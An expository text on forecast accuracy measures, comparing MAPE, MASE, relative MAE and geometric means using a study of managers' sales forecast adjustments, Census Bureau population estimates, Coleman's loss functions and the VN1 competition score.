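Ranking methods by their MAE on each series avoids bad denominators, but it ignores how far one method is ahead of another. Dividing a method's error on each task by a baseline's error on the same task, then averaging the ratios, keeps that information. The kind of average matters, because an arithmetic mean favours the baseline. Andrey Davydenko and Robert Fildes, then both at Lancaster University, encountered this problem when they studied whether managers improve their software's sales forecasts.

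### One company's forecasts before and after

Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, used data from a leading European supplier of household and personal care products. Each month, software forecast the next month's demand for each product, and managers could change the forecast if they had information that the software didn't use. The data cover 412 products and 6,882 forecasts from March 2004 to July 2007. Managers changed 4,779 of the forecasts (69%), raising 3,394 by an average of about 51% and lowering 1,385 by an average of about 25%.

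The researchers scored the software's number and the managers' number for every changed forecast. In this table, the software's score comes first in each cell and the managers' second:

| Measure | Raised | Lowered | All changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 38.9% → 61.5% | 70.5% → 45.1% | 47.9% → 56.9% |
| MAPE, 2% trimmed | 31.0% → 40.6% | 48.7% → 30.1% | 34.5% → 37.2% |
| Median percentage error | 25.5% → 20.7% | 23.9% → 17.3% | 25.0% → 20.0% |
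| MASE | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.70 | 0.96 → 0.90 |
| Average relative MAE | 1.00 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 0.71 | 1.00 → 0.90 |

The managers' changes made the forecasts clearly worse as measured by MAPE, but cut the median percentage error by a fifth. MASE improved by about 6%, entirely because of the forecasts they lowered, and the average relative MAE, the researchers' own measure, improved by 10%. The managers' forecast was closer to actual demand than the original in 57% of cases (66% when they lowered the forecast and 53% when they raised it).

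A few months with very low demand explain much of the MAPE result. Trimming the most extreme 2% of the percentage errors lowers the managers' MAPE from 56.9% to 37.2%, so those errors made up more than a third of the total. The managers are still behind on the trimmed MAPE, for a second reason.

Suppose the software forecasts 200 units and the managers raise this to 300. If demand is 300, the percentage error falls from 33% to zero. If demand is 200, it rises from zero to 50%. The absolute error changes by 100 units either way, but MAPE weights the harm one and a half times as heavily as the benefit. Now suppose the managers lower the forecast to 100. If demand is 100, the percentage error falls from 100% to zero, and if demand is 200, it rises from zero to 50%, so the benefit counts twice as much as the harm. Raises tend to increase the error when demand is low, which makes MAPE's denominator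 small, and cuts tend to increase it when demand is high, which makes the denominator large.

In the company's data, the benefit of a raise grew with demand within products (the rank correlation averaged about 0.47), and the benefit of a cut shrank (about -0.44). MAPE therefore understated the value of the raises, which outnumbered the cuts by more than two to one, and overstated the value of the cuts. Franses and Legerstee concluded in 2010, from squared percentage errors, that experts' forecasts were no better than a model's. Davydenko and Fildes point out that squaring makes both problems worse.

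### Halving one error and doubling another

Suppose the managers halve the software's error on one product and double it on another. The error ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their arithmetic mean is 1.25, so the managers seem 25% worse than the software. With the managers as the baseline, the ratios are 2 and 0.5. Their mean is again 1.25, but now the software seems 25% worse. The geometric mean is the square root of 0.5 × 2, which is 1 whichever baseline is used.

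The arithmetic mean can only err in the baseline's favour. For any positive ratio r,

$$r+\frac{1}{r} = 2+\frac{(r-1)^2}{r} \ge 2$$

The same inequality holds after averaging over tasks, so the mean of the ratios and the mean of their inverses add up to at least 2. Both means can be above 1, as in the example, which makes each method look worse than the other, but they can't both be below 1.

The choice of baseline can also change the order of two other methods. In this example, X and Y are the methods under comparison, and P and Q are two possible baselines:

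| | Error, task 1 | Error, task 2 | Mean ratio to P | Mean ratio to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Y | 20 | 20 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| P | 20 | 80 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Q | 40 | 40 | 1.25 | 1 |

X scores better than Y if the evaluator divides by P's errors, but worse if the evaluator divides by Q's. With geometric means, X and Y both score 0.5 against either baseline.

Computer engineers met this problem before forecasters paid it much attention. They often divide the time a machine needs for each test program by the time of a reference machine, then average the results. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, warned that the arithmetic mean of such normalized results leads to mistaken conclusions and recommended the geometric mean. The proof that the baseline then has no effect on the ranking is short. Let $a_i$, $b_i$ and $c_i$ be the errors of method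 A, baseline B and method C on task i, and let $w_i$ be the weight of the task, with all weights adding up to 1. The geometric mean of A's ratios is

$$G_{A/B}=\prod_i\left(\frac{a_i}{b_i}\right)^{w_i}=\frac{\prod_i a_i^{w_i}}{\prod_i b_i^{w_i}}$$

C's score has the same denominator. Dividing one score by the other gives

$$\frac{G_{A/B}}{G_{C/B}}=\prod_i\left(\frac{a_i}{c_i}\right)^{w_i}$$

The baseline's errors cancel, so A is ahead of C whichever baseline is used, or if none is used. Swapping A and B turns $G_{A/B}$ into its inverse, so if A scores 0.8 relative to B (20% better), B scores 1.25 relative to A. The proof requires weights that don't depend on the baseline.

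### MASE as an average of ratios

MASE doesn't look like an average of ratios, but over several series it is one. All the errors in series i share a denominator, the average naive error in that series' history. If the series has $n_i$ forecasts, its absolute errors add up to $n_i$ times its MAE, so its scaled errors add up to $n_i$ times the ratio $r_i$ of its MAE to the naive error. Averaging over all forecasts therefore gives

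$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\sum_i n_i r_i}{\sum_i n_i},\qquad r_i=\frac{\text{MAE}_i}{\text{naive error}_i}$$

MASE is an arithmetic mean of these error ratios, weighted by the number of forecasts. Suppose a method reduces the naive error from 40 to 20 on one series and increases it from 20 to 40 on another. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, so the MASE is 1.25 if both series have the same number of forecasts. Even a perfect forecast can lower a ratio by only 1, but a bad one can raise it without limit. Davydenko and Fildes conclude that a MASE above 1 doesn't show that the benchmark was better on average.

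This bias can't explain why MASE showed a smaller improvement from the managers' changes than the average relative MAE did. It favours the naive forecast, which is the benchmark in MASE, and the software's and managers' errors have the same denominators. The more likely cause is the extra weight that MASE gives to products with a steady history. The researchers found that some scaled errors were extremely large for this reason, mainly in short series. But MASE and the average relative MAE differed by only about four percentage points overall, and both favoured the managers, whereas MAPE favoured the software. On this evidence, the fault in MASE is real but small for comparisons like this one.

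### The average relative MAE

Davydenko and Fildes wanted a measure that depends on absolute errors, so that each unit of error on a product costs the same in either direction, but that can also combine products of any size. They compute the software's MAE and the managers' MAE for each product over the same months, take the ratio, and combine the ratios in a geometric mean weighted by the number of forecasts:

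$$\text{AvgRelMAE}=\left(\prod_i r_i^{\,n_i}\right)^{1/\sum_i n_i}=\exp\left(\frac{\sum_i n_i\ln r_i}{\sum_i n_i}\right),\qquad r_i=\frac{\text{MAE}_i^{\text{managers}}}{\text{MAE}_i^{\text{software}}}$$

A value of 0.90 means that the managers' MAE was 10% lower than the software's in a typical product. Here is an invented company with three products:

| Product | Months | Software's MAE | Managers' MAE | Ratio | Months × ln(ratio) |
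|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soap | 12 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | -2.68 |
| Shampoo | 12 | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | -8.32 |
| Sponges | 6 | 4 | 12 | 3.0 | 6.59 |
| Total | 30 | | | | -4.40 |

Dividing -4.40 by 30 gives -0.147, and the exponential of that is 0.86. This is the geometric mean of the ratios, and it means the managers improved the forecasts by about 14%. The weighted arithmetic mean of the same ratios is 1.12, which would mean they made the forecasts 12% worse. With the managers as the baseline, the arithmetic mean is 1.37, so the software appears to be 37% worse than the managers. The geometric mean becomes 1.16, the inverse of 0.86.

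It is important to compute each product's MAE before taking any ratio. The alternative, the geometric mean relative absolute error (GMRAE), divides each error by the baseline's error in the same month and takes the geometric mean of the ratios. Suppose one method misses by 1, 1, 1 and 20 in four months and another misses by 4 every month. The GMRAE of the first against the second is 0.53, which looks like a 47% improvement, but the first method's MAE is 5.75, against 4 for the second. GMRAE favors methods that are often almost exactly right and occasionally far off. It also has to leave out every month in which either forecast was perfect.

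If every product has only one forecast, the average relative MAE becomes GMRAE and has the same fault. In the researchers' experiments, the resulting bias became negligible once each product had more than four forecasts. The measure also requires both MAEs to be above zero for every product. An MAE close to zero is a problem too, because a geometric mean is as sensitive to tiny ratios as an arithmetic mean is to huge ones. If managers double the error on nine products and cut it to a thousandth of its size on one other, the average relative MAE is 0.94, which suggests that their changes improved accuracy overall.

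Trimming helps with such cases. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, recommend leaving out the products with the lowest 5% and highest 5% of values of $n_i \ln r_i$, and report that any trim between 2% and 10% works reasonably well. Trimming distorts MAPE and MASE more than the average relative MAE, because their errors are heavily skewed while the log ratios are roughly symmetric. On the company's data, trimming changed the average relative MAE from 0.90 to 0.89.

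Chen and colleagues also object that, because each ratio is made of two MAEs, one enormous error can determine a product's ratio even if the managers did better in every other month. If the software misses by 10 in each of twelve months, and the managers miss by 5 in eleven of them and by 125 in the twelfth, the ratio is 1.5. As with sMAPE's ceiling, whether this is a flaw depends on whether the large miss was real or a recording mistake.

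### Whether managers should stop raising forecasts

The company's records came from a larger study of more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies, described in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009). In three of the companies, managers' changes improved accuracy on average. Fildes and Goodwin reported the results to practitioners in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007). Outside the fourth company, a retailer, the changes had lowered MAPE by only 3.6 percentage points. They would have lowered it by more than 20 points if managers had been allowed to lower forecasts but not raise them. Fildes and Goodwin thought a ban on raising forecasts was unrealistic for most companies and asked for more care with raises instead.

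Part of that 20-point gain must come from MAPE itself, since a rule that permits only cuts lowers forecasts, and MAPE is biased towards low forecasts. In the one company that Davydenko and Fildes rescored, a ban on raises would have reduced accuracy, because raises lowered the MAE by an average of 4% (p < 0.05). That is a small gain for 3,394 interventions, and cuts lowered the MAE by 29%. So there is still reason to be suspicious of raises when accuracy is measured by MAE, but not to forbid them. Some raises were also mistaken whatever the metric. In the three companies other than the retailer, more than a third of raises were in the wrong direction, meaning that demand was below even the software's forecast.

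At the retailer, raising the forecasts had increased MAPE from 32% to 65%, and 83% of the raises were too large or in the wrong direction. This happened because the forecasters were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than predicting demand itself, and calling the result a forecast. Such an estimate is a high quantile of demand, which MAPE penalizes severely. A better average of error ratios would not have helped, because these estimates should have been scored with the pinball loss or a similar metric.

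Later evidence is less favourable to managers. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) analysed the 147,000 forecasts from six studies that Goodwin summarised in Foresight. Managers' changes improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products, though lowering forecasts typically helped, especially when the cuts were large. Goodwin's statement that the changes reduced accuracy can still be true if the losses were larger than the gains. The researchers found little sign that managers made good use of information the software lacked, but correcting the managers' forecasts for their usual bias improved them.

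### Which measures give repeatable rankings

Ratios to a naive forecast had a good reputation among researchers long before MASE. In 1992, Armstrong and Collopy tested six measures on 90 annual and 101 quarterly series from the M-competition. Three were relative to the naive forecast: GMRAE; the median of the same ratios; and "percent better", the share of forecasts closer than the naive one. The others were RMSE, MAPE and the median percentage error. The test did not include sMAPE's forerunner, the adjusted MAPE.

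The main criterion was reliability. The researchers split the annual series into five groups of 18 and the quarterly series into five groups of about 20. Within each group, they ranked 11 forecasting methods (13 for quarterly data) by each measure, then checked how well the rankings from different groups agreed. They also calculated how many annual series each measure would need to give results as statistically significant as percent better gave with 18. A second criterion was validity, which they judged by each measure's agreement with a consensus ranking of all six. They graded the last three criteria in the table by their own judgment:

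| Measure | Reliability (average correlation) | Annual series needed | Agreement with consensus | Protection against outliers | Sensitivity to small changes | Relation to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.20 | 170 | 0.62 | poor | good | good |
| MAPE | 0.50 | 49 | 0.90 | poor | good | fair |
| Median percentage error | 0.40 | 55 | 0.89 | good | poor | fair |
| GMRAE | 0.53 | 18 | 0.89 | fair | good | poor |
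| Median relative error | 0.58 | 19 | 0.88 | good | poor | poor |
| Percent better | 0.70 | 18 | 0.69 | good | poor | poor |

No measure was best in every respect, so their recommendations depended on the purpose. For tuning the parameters of one model, they recommended GMRAE, because it responds to small improvements and doesn't favour low forecasts as MAPE does. For choosing between methods, they recommended the median relative error if there are few series and the median percentage error if there are more. They advised against RMSE for any comparison across series. According to *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Fildes recommended GMRAE and the median percentage error in the same year. Ahlburg (1992), however, wondered in *A Commentary on Error Measures* whether the choice was just a matter of personal taste.

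A measure can rank methods consistently without measuring what matters. Percent better, the most repeatable measure, doesn't take into account the size of the errors. Chen and colleagues add that this kind of reliability test assumes that the forecasting methods perform consistently across groups of series, which is hard to guarantee. The six measures agreed much better with each other when there were more data. For forecasts one year ahead, the average correlation between two measures was 0.34 with 18 series and 0.68 with all 90, so much of the disagreement between metrics in small studies may be noise.

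Armstrong and Collopy also tried a measure close to the average relative MAE, twenty years before Davydenko and Fildes. They added up a method's absolute errors over all the periods it forecast for a series, divided by the naive forecast's total, and took the geometric mean over the series. Using totals made extreme ratios much rarer. Among annual series, 0.3% of the ratios were below 0.01 or above 10, compared with 2.1% for forecasts one year ahead alone. But the rankings from small groups agreed less well with the full sample's ranking for one period ahead (0.51, against 0.77 for GMRAE), and they saw no benefit in the method. This was a harsh test, because it compared rankings based on several periods with a ranking for the first period alone. For the longest forecasts, the totals did slightly better than the single-period ratios (0.69 against 0.65).

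### What a halving is worth

Armstrong and Collopy rated the relative measures "poor" for decisions because these measures score reductions in error from 40 to 20, from 20 to 10 and from 10 to 5 equally. If these are units of stock, the first reduction removes 20 units of error and the last removes 5. The average relative MAE has the same property. Suppose managers increase the error on a company's largest product from 1,000 to 1,200 units and halve it from 10 to 5 on each of two small ones. The geometric mean of 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 is 0.67, an apparent improvement of a third, but the total error has grown from 1,020 to 1,210 units.

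The same argument had already divided computer engineers. Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied to Fleming and Wallace that the time a machine needs for its whole workload is the real measure of its speed. The geometric mean is consistent whatever the reference machine, Smith wrote, but "it is consistently wrong". He took one of Fleming and Wallace's own examples, in which one program makes up 60% of the workload and another 40%:

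| | Processor X | Processor Y | Processor Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, program 1 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Time, program 2 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Weighted arithmetic mean | 28 | 38 | 32 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 26.4 | 23.0 | 30.3 |

Processor Y is the slowest by total time and the fastest by the geometric mean. Smith's rule was to add up the times first and divide by the reference machine's total only at the end. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a supplement to a computer architecture textbook, warns that geometric means don't predict running time. Under Smith's rule, the choice of reference doesn't affect the ranking either, because every machine's total is divided by the same number. So baseline-invariance alone is not a reason to prefer the geometric mean.

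Smith's rule works for computers because a second on one program is worth the same as a second on another. Forecasters often can't add errors on unrelated series in this way, but they can sensibly use the geometric mean to describe a method's typical proportional improvement over the baseline on a task drawn from the collection. A company with one set of accounts can add its errors if it first multiplies each product's error by what a unit of error costs, and it can then compare the totals.

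Changing the weights in the geometric mean can move it closer to total cost. If each product's weight is its share of the baseline's total error, the three-product example scores 1.18, compared with 1.19 for the ratio of the totals. The two nearly agree whenever the ratios are near 1, because ln r is then close to r - 1. But these weights depend on the baseline, so changing the baseline can again change the ranking. Weights based on a fixed quantity, such as each product's annual sales value, avoid this.

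Davydenko and Fildes weighted each product by its number of forecasts and reported no total in units or money. Their 10% is good evidence that the managers usually knew something useful, but the company could have lost money on the changes if the failures were concentrated in its largest products. The researchers acknowledge that accuracy is only an indirect guide to supply chain performance. They expect most companies to keep MAPE anyway, and advise forecasters there to aim for a good score on the company's measure and privately use something like the average relative MAE to find out what is really happening.

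## Population estimates for places of very different size

A company can weight its products by what a unit of error costs, but an error in a population estimate has no single cost, because thousands of agencies use the estimates for different purposes. The US Census Bureau takes a census every ten years and estimates the population of every county, city and township each year in between. Each new census count is the actual, A, and the estimate for the same date is the forecast, F. When the Bureau evaluates its estimates, it treats the whole difference as an error in the estimate, although a census also miscounts people.

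The U.S. Census Bureau's *Population Growth Holds Steady in Midsized Cities Amid Widespread Slowdown* (2026) covers 19,483 cities and towns. Three quarters of them have fewer than 5,000 residents, while New York has 8.6 million. Which estimates rank best therefore depends mostly on errors in the largest places under MAE, and on errors in the smallest places under percentage errors.

### Which places decide the score

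*Evaluation of 2000 Subcounty Population Estimates* compares the Bureau's estimates for 40,630 cities, villages and townships with the 2000 census. The MAPE was 35.1% for places with fewer than 100 people, 4.0% for those with 50,000 to 99,999, and 12.4% overall. Places with fewer than 1,000 people held 1.3% of the population but contributed about 72% of the summed percentage errors.

The weight of small places in the average affects whether the estimates seem worth producing. For places with more than 100,000 people, the estimates had a MAPE of 4.3%, against 9.1% for reusing the 1990 census. For places with fewer than 500, the census did better, with 19.1% against 20.6% for the estimates. The overall gap was therefore small, at 12.4% for the estimates and 14.0% for the census.

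Squared errors have the opposite problem, because the largest places can dominate the total. *Evaluating Current and Alternative Methods to Produce 2010 County Population Estimates* (Yowell and Devine, 2013) compared estimates from several methods with the 2010 census in all 3,143 counties, from Loving County, Texas (82 people) to Los Angeles County (9.8 million). For the Census Bureau's own method, which updates the last census with records of births, deaths and migration, the 112 largest counties account for 89% of the summed squared error.

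They also tested a simpler method, which multiplies the number of homes in a county by the share that are occupied and by the average household size. One version took these rates from the 2000 census, and another took them from five years of a household survey:

| Method | MAPE | RMSE (people) | Error in national total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births, deaths and migration | 2.91% | 7,192 | -0.3% |
| Homes, survey rates | 5.80% | 19,676 | -4.3% |
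| Homes, 2000 census rates | 6.38% | 13,173 | +2.4% |

The survey version has a lower MAPE than the census version but a higher RMSE. The survey rates were generally too low, which produces a very large error in a county of several million people. The survey version was slightly more accurate on average in counties below 250,000 people and less accurate in larger ones. Which version is better therefore depends on how much weight large counties should get.

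### A family of losses between MAE and MAPE

Coleman (2025), in *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions*, makes that choice explicit. "Cross-sectional" means that the predictions cover many places at one date. Coleman, who began the work at the Census Bureau, gives each place the loss

$$L(F,A)=|F-A|^p\,A^q$$

and adds up the losses. The exponent p determines how fast the loss grows with the miss, and q determines how much the size of the place reduces it. With p = 1 and q = 0, the loss is the absolute error, so the average is MAE. With p = 1 and q = -1, it is the absolute error divided by the actual, so the average is MAPE. Values of q in between give intermediate weights. For q = -1/2, the loss is the miss divided by the square root of the population, which is also the geometric mean of the absolute and the relative error.

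To see how size enters, let r be the relative error, so that the miss is rA. The loss becomes

$$(rA)^p A^q = r^p A^{p+q}$$

For the same percentage error, the loss is proportional to the population A raised to the power p + q. Statisticians call p + q the degree of homogeneity, and *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) notes that a smaller degree puts more weight on small values.

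Coleman requires four things of a loss:

- Equal misses above and below the actual cost the same.
- A larger miss costs more.
- The same miss, counted in people, costs less in a larger place.
- The same percentage miss costs more in a larger place.

The argument for the third condition is that missing 500 people is serious in a town of 1,000 and close to a rounding error in a city of a million. (The formula printed for this condition has the wrong sign, but the text is clear.) It requires q to be negative. The fourth requires p + q to be positive, so q must lie between -p and 0. The common metrics sit on the borders of this range or outside it:

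| Metric | p | q | Loss in a place 100 times as large, same percentage error | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 1 | 0 | 100 times | third |
| RMSE | 2 | 0 | 10,000 times | third |
| Miss ÷ √A | 1 | -1/2 | 10 times | none |
| Webster–Saint-Laguë | 2 | -1 | 100 times | none |
| MAPE | 1 | -1 | the same | fourth |
| Root mean squared percentage error | 2 | -2 | the same | fourth |

The Webster–Saint-Laguë rule comes from a method of dividing parliamentary seats in proportion to population, and Coleman recommends it for estimates used in allocation. It also has a statistical justification. If each resident adds an independent error with variance σ², the expected squared error for a place with population A is σ²A, and dividing by A leaves σ² for every place.

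The 2010 county data don't fit that assumption well. Counties with 250,000 to 499,999 people are about 50 times as large as counties with 5,000 to 9,999, so under the assumption their RMSE should be about 7 times as large. In Yowell and Devine's figures for the Bureau's method, it was 20 times as large (8,546 against 428). The rule would therefore give a typical county in the larger group about eight times the loss of one in the smaller group.

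Coleman compares the Webster–Saint-Laguë loss with MAPE on six invented areas of 100 to 100,000 people. At first every estimate is off by 2%. Then the errors in the five larger areas fall to 1%, and the error in the smallest grows from 2 people to 10. MAPE rises from 2% to 2.5%, while the mean loss falls from 11.1 to 2.9. This is a good argument against MAPE, but MAE also falls, from 554 to 278, so the example gives no reason to prefer the Webster–Saint-Laguë loss to MAE.

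### Three places and two sets of estimates

Two sets of population estimates, X and Y, cover a village of 1,000 people, a town of 50,000 and a city of 2,000,000. Set X is better for the village and the town, and set Y is better for the city.

| | Village | Town | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 1,000 | 50,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Estimate, X | 1,050 | 48,000 | 1,950,000 |
| Estimate, Y | 1,250 | 53,000 | 1,970,000 |
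| Miss, X | 50 (5%) | 2,000 (4%) | 50,000 (2.5%) |
| Miss, Y | 250 (25%) | 3,000 (6%) | 30,000 (1.5%) |

With p = 1, the total losses for five values of q are:

| q | Total loss, X | Total loss, Y | Y ÷ X | City's share of X's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (MAE) | 52,050 | 33,250 | 0.64 | 96% |
| -0.25 | 1,472 | 1,043 | 0.71 | 90% |
| -0.5 | 45.9 | 42.5 | 0.93 | 77% |
| -0.75 | 1.82 | 2.87 | 1.58 | 52% |
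| -1 (MAPE) | 0.115 | 0.325 | 2.83 | 22% |

The totals in different rows have different units, so only the comparison within a row means anything. Y wins at the top of the table and X at the bottom. They tie when Y's advantage in the city equals X's combined advantage in the other two places:

$$20{,}000\cdot 2{,}000{,}000^{q}=200\cdot 1{,}000^{q}+1{,}000\cdot 50{,}000^{q}$$

Solving this numerically gives q ≈ -0.545. With p = 2, the tie is at q ≈ -1.28, so q is hard to interpret without knowing p.

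With p = 1, a miss in the larger place is as bad as one in the smaller place if it is bigger by a factor of the population ratio, larger to smaller, raised to the power -q. At the value of q where X and Y tie, missing 50 people in the village is as bad as missing about 3,100 in the city. X is the better choice for someone who would tolerate a larger miss in the city relative to those 50 people, and Y for someone who would tolerate only a smaller one.

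Two other proposals that Coleman mentions would lead to choosing Y. One sets q = -1/2 and was apparently meant for the Census Bureau's local poverty estimates. The other, by Bryan, sets q = log(range of the actuals)/25 - 1, which is -0.42 here. Bryan's exponent changes when somebody adds a bigger city to the list, which is hard to defend if q is meant to express how much size matters.

### Where sMAPE falls

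sMAPE has no place in this family, because its denominator includes the estimate. It can be rewritten as the percentage error times a correction:

$$\frac{2|F-A|}{F+A}=\frac{|F-A|}{A}\cdot\frac{2}{1+F/A}$$

The population cancels in sMAPE, as it does in MAPE, so the village counts as much as the city. The correction is below 1 when the estimate is too high and above 1 when it is too low, and it moves further from 1 as the percentage error grows. In the example, X's sMAPE and MAPE both round to 3.8%, while Y's sMAPE is 9.9% and its MAPE is 10.8%. Goodwin and Lawton showed that sMAPE scores equal misses above and below the actual value differently, so it breaks Coleman's first condition as well as the fourth.

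The sMAPE correction brings the two worst percentage errors among the 2010 county estimates closer together. The Bureau estimated 57 people in Loving County, where the census counted 82, and 131 in Kalawao County, Hawaii, where the census counted 90. The percentage errors are 30% and 46%, but the sMAPE terms are 36% and 37%.

*Enhancing GHSL Population Grids Using Hexagon KH-9 Built-up Data* (2025), a study of past population patterns around Istanbul, uses sMAPE partly because it reduces the asymmetry of percentage errors in areas with few people. However, sMAPE still gives those areas the same weight as heavily populated ones. If a county consists of one place with 1 resident and another with 9,999, and the estimates are 2 and 9,999, the error of one person produces a MAPE of 50% and an sMAPE of 33%. *A Hybrid State-Space Approach for Census-Tract Population Estimation* (2026) reports MAPE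 alongside MAE because a few nearly empty neighbourhoods can push MAPE above 100%.

### Adding up the losses

The companion paper, Coleman's *Total Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* (2025), covers how to combine the losses of individual places into a total. Every place must use the same loss formula, and the total must not depend on the order of the places and must rise whenever any one place's loss rises. Coleman concludes that only three kinds of total qualify: the sum, the product, and a sum of the sorted losses with positive weights, such as one that counts the worst loss twice.

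The last requirement rules out medians, maximums and trimmed means. X's median percentage error is 4%, and it would still be 4% if X's error in the village grew from 5% to 50%. This insensitivity is a drawback of the medians and trimming that several forecasting researchers recommend, but it also limits the effect of a mistyped census count.

The paper's proof doesn't fully support its conclusion, because it considers only addition, multiplication and sorting, and other totals also meet the requirements. For example, if three places have positive losses a, b and c, the total ab + ac + bc doesn't depend on their order and rises with each loss, but it is none of these three kinds. Ruling it out requires a further assumption, such as that the trade-off between two places doesn't depend on the loss in a third.

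Coleman also shows that taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, but the inference that a sum is always enough holds only if the evaluator also replaces each loss by its logarithm. With the same losses, a sum and a product can rank estimates differently. In a product, the factors A^q are the same for every set of estimates and cancel, as the baseline does in a geometric mean of error ratios, so X wins in the example whatever the value of q. A single perfect estimate also makes a product zero, which is why Coleman rejects the geometric mean of percentage errors. This happens in practice. The Bureau's method matched the 2010 census exactly in two counties, so its geometric mean would be zero despite the errors in the other 3,141.

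### Money per head and one report per place

Coleman's conditions are judgements about size, and some users of population estimates would reject them. The Census Project's *Increased Accuracy in Population Estimates is Critical for Distributing Federal Funds* (2024) reports that population estimates are used to distribute over $2 trillion in US federal funding each year. Suppose one program pays $100 per resident. It would misallocate $5.2 million using the estimates in set X and $3.3 million using those in set Y. An official who wants to minimise the misallocated amount needs q = 0, which Coleman's third condition forbids. The condition makes sense only if losing $5,000 hurts a village more than a city, which is a plausible claim, but one about harm rather than accuracy.

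If the program divides a fixed budget instead, only errors in each place's share matter. Estimates that are all 5% too high would still divide the money correctly. Yowell and Devine also measured errors in shares, by adding up the absolute errors in the counties' shares of the national population. The version with survey rates did slightly better than the one with 2000 census rates (0.0306 against 0.0321), despite a much worse RMSE, because errors in the national total don't affect this measure.

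Someone who reports on each place separately wants q = -1, which the fourth condition forbids. Local governments can formally challenge their own estimates, under rules that the Bureau amended in January 2026 (The Census Project, *Bureau Amends the Rules for the Population Estimates Challenge Program*, 2026). A village that challenges its estimate gains nothing from an accurate estimate for Chicago. *An aggregate learning approach for interpretable semi-supervised population prediction and disaggregation* (2019), which concerns population maps, also argues for relative errors, but weights them by land area. No value of q can reproduce this weighting, which favours large, empty regions.

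For users between these positions, Coleman suggests that the evaluator show a decision-maker pairs of misses and populations and ask how acceptable each is, from 0 to 100%. Subtracting each answer from 100 gives a loss, and regressing the logarithm of the loss on the logarithms of the miss and the population gives estimates of p and q. If doubling a miss doubles the loss, and missing 50 people in a town of 1,000 seems as bad as missing 500 in a city of 100,000, then p = 1 and q = -1/2. Coleman warns that forecasters could choose exponents that make their own estimates look better, so a disinterested person has to supply the answers. Yowell and Devine took a similar precaution by choosing their measures with outside researchers before making the comparison.

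The exponent q also affects which estimate a forecaster should give, which Coleman doesn't discuss. If a place is equally likely to have 80 or 120 residents, an estimate of 80 minimizes the expected loss when p = 1 and q is negative, as it does under MAPE. Under the Webster–Saint-Laguë loss, the best estimate is 96. An evaluator can avoid this effect by using the last census count in A^q, so that the new count doesn't affect the weight.

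Sometimes the exponent q hardly matters. The Bureau's births-and-deaths method had the lowest MAPE in all eight size groups of counties and the lowest RMSE overall, so it would probably beat the methods based on homes at any sensible q. When the ranking does depend on q, as with X and Y, an evaluator can publish the value of q at which the two methods tie, so that readers can tell which is better for their purpose.

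## The VN1 sales competition: one pooled score for 15,000 series

The VN1 competition of autumn 2024 weighted every unit sold equally, regardless of product. Nicolas Vandeput, who runs the supply-chain consultancy SupChains, organised it with two software firms, Flieber and Syrup Tech. More than 250 people and teams forecast 13 weeks of sales for about 15,000 combinations of product and location. Zanotti (2025), in *The cost of ensembling*, counts 15,053 weekly series from 328 warehouses and 46 online retailers, most of them in the United States.

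In a practice phase, entrants could submit forecasts for October to December 2023, see their scores and try again. In the phase that counted, they had sales data up to 1 January 2024 and forecast the weeks from 8 January to 1 April. Each entrant could submit only once and learned the score after the deadline.

### The Score and three products

Vandeput's metric, which he calls simply the Score, has two terms:

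$$\text{Score}=\frac{\sum|F-A|}{\sum A}+\frac{\left|\sum(F-A)\right|}{\sum A}$$

Both sums run over all products and weeks at once. The first term is the pooled WAPE. The second is the pooled bias, the gap between total forecast and total sales as a share of total sales.

Here are two forecasts, X and Y, for a shop with three products:

| | Actual | Forecast X | Error X | Forecast Y | Error Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
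| Kettles | 800 | 740 | -60 | 720 | -80 |
| Lamps | 150 | 130 | -20 | 210 | +60 |
| Mugs | 50 | 40 | -10 | 70 | +20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 910 | -90 | 1,000 | 0 |

X has a WAPE of 90/1,000, or 9%, and a bias of 9%, so its Score is 18%. Y has a WAPE of 16% and no bias, so its Score is 16%. Y wins, although X is closer on every product, because Y's surplus of lamps and mugs cancels its shortage of kettles in the bias term.

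A little algebra shows how far this can go. Let O be the total of all over-forecasts, U the total of all under-forecasts and D total sales. The absolute errors add up to O + U, and the signed errors to O - U, so

$$\text{Score}=\frac{(O+U)+|O-U|}{D}=\frac{2\max(O,U)}{D}$$

The Score is twice the larger of the two totals, so the smaller one has no effect. X has 90 units of under-forecasts and no over-forecasts. If X had forecast 140 mugs instead of 40, nearly three times what the shop sold, its totals would be 80 under and 90 over, and its Score would still be 18%.

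### What the bias term prevents and what it hides

Vandeput uses the Score with all his clients and calls it a good trade-off between simplicity and business value. In *Forecasting metrics*, a chapter of his Manning textbook, he warns that some metrics promote biased forecasts. MAE does so for slow sellers. Kolassa and the textbook chapter *Forecasting competitions* recommend checking bias as well as accuracy.

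A product might sell 5 units in 30% of weeks and nothing in the others, an average of 1.5 a week. On WAPE alone, a forecast of zero scores 100% and a forecast of 1.5 scores 140%, so zero gets the better score. With the bias term added, zero scores 200% and 1.5 still scores 140%. Forecasting zero for every product always gives a Score of 200%, because it misses all the sales. Forecasting each product's true average always does better if there are enough products for chance errors in the total to be small.

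But the bias term measures only the error in the total. A chain with 1,000 such products could pick 300 at random, forecast 5 units a week for each, and forecast zero for the other 700, which it would then never stock. The total would be right on average, and the expected Score would be 140%, the same as for a forecast of 1.5 everywhere.

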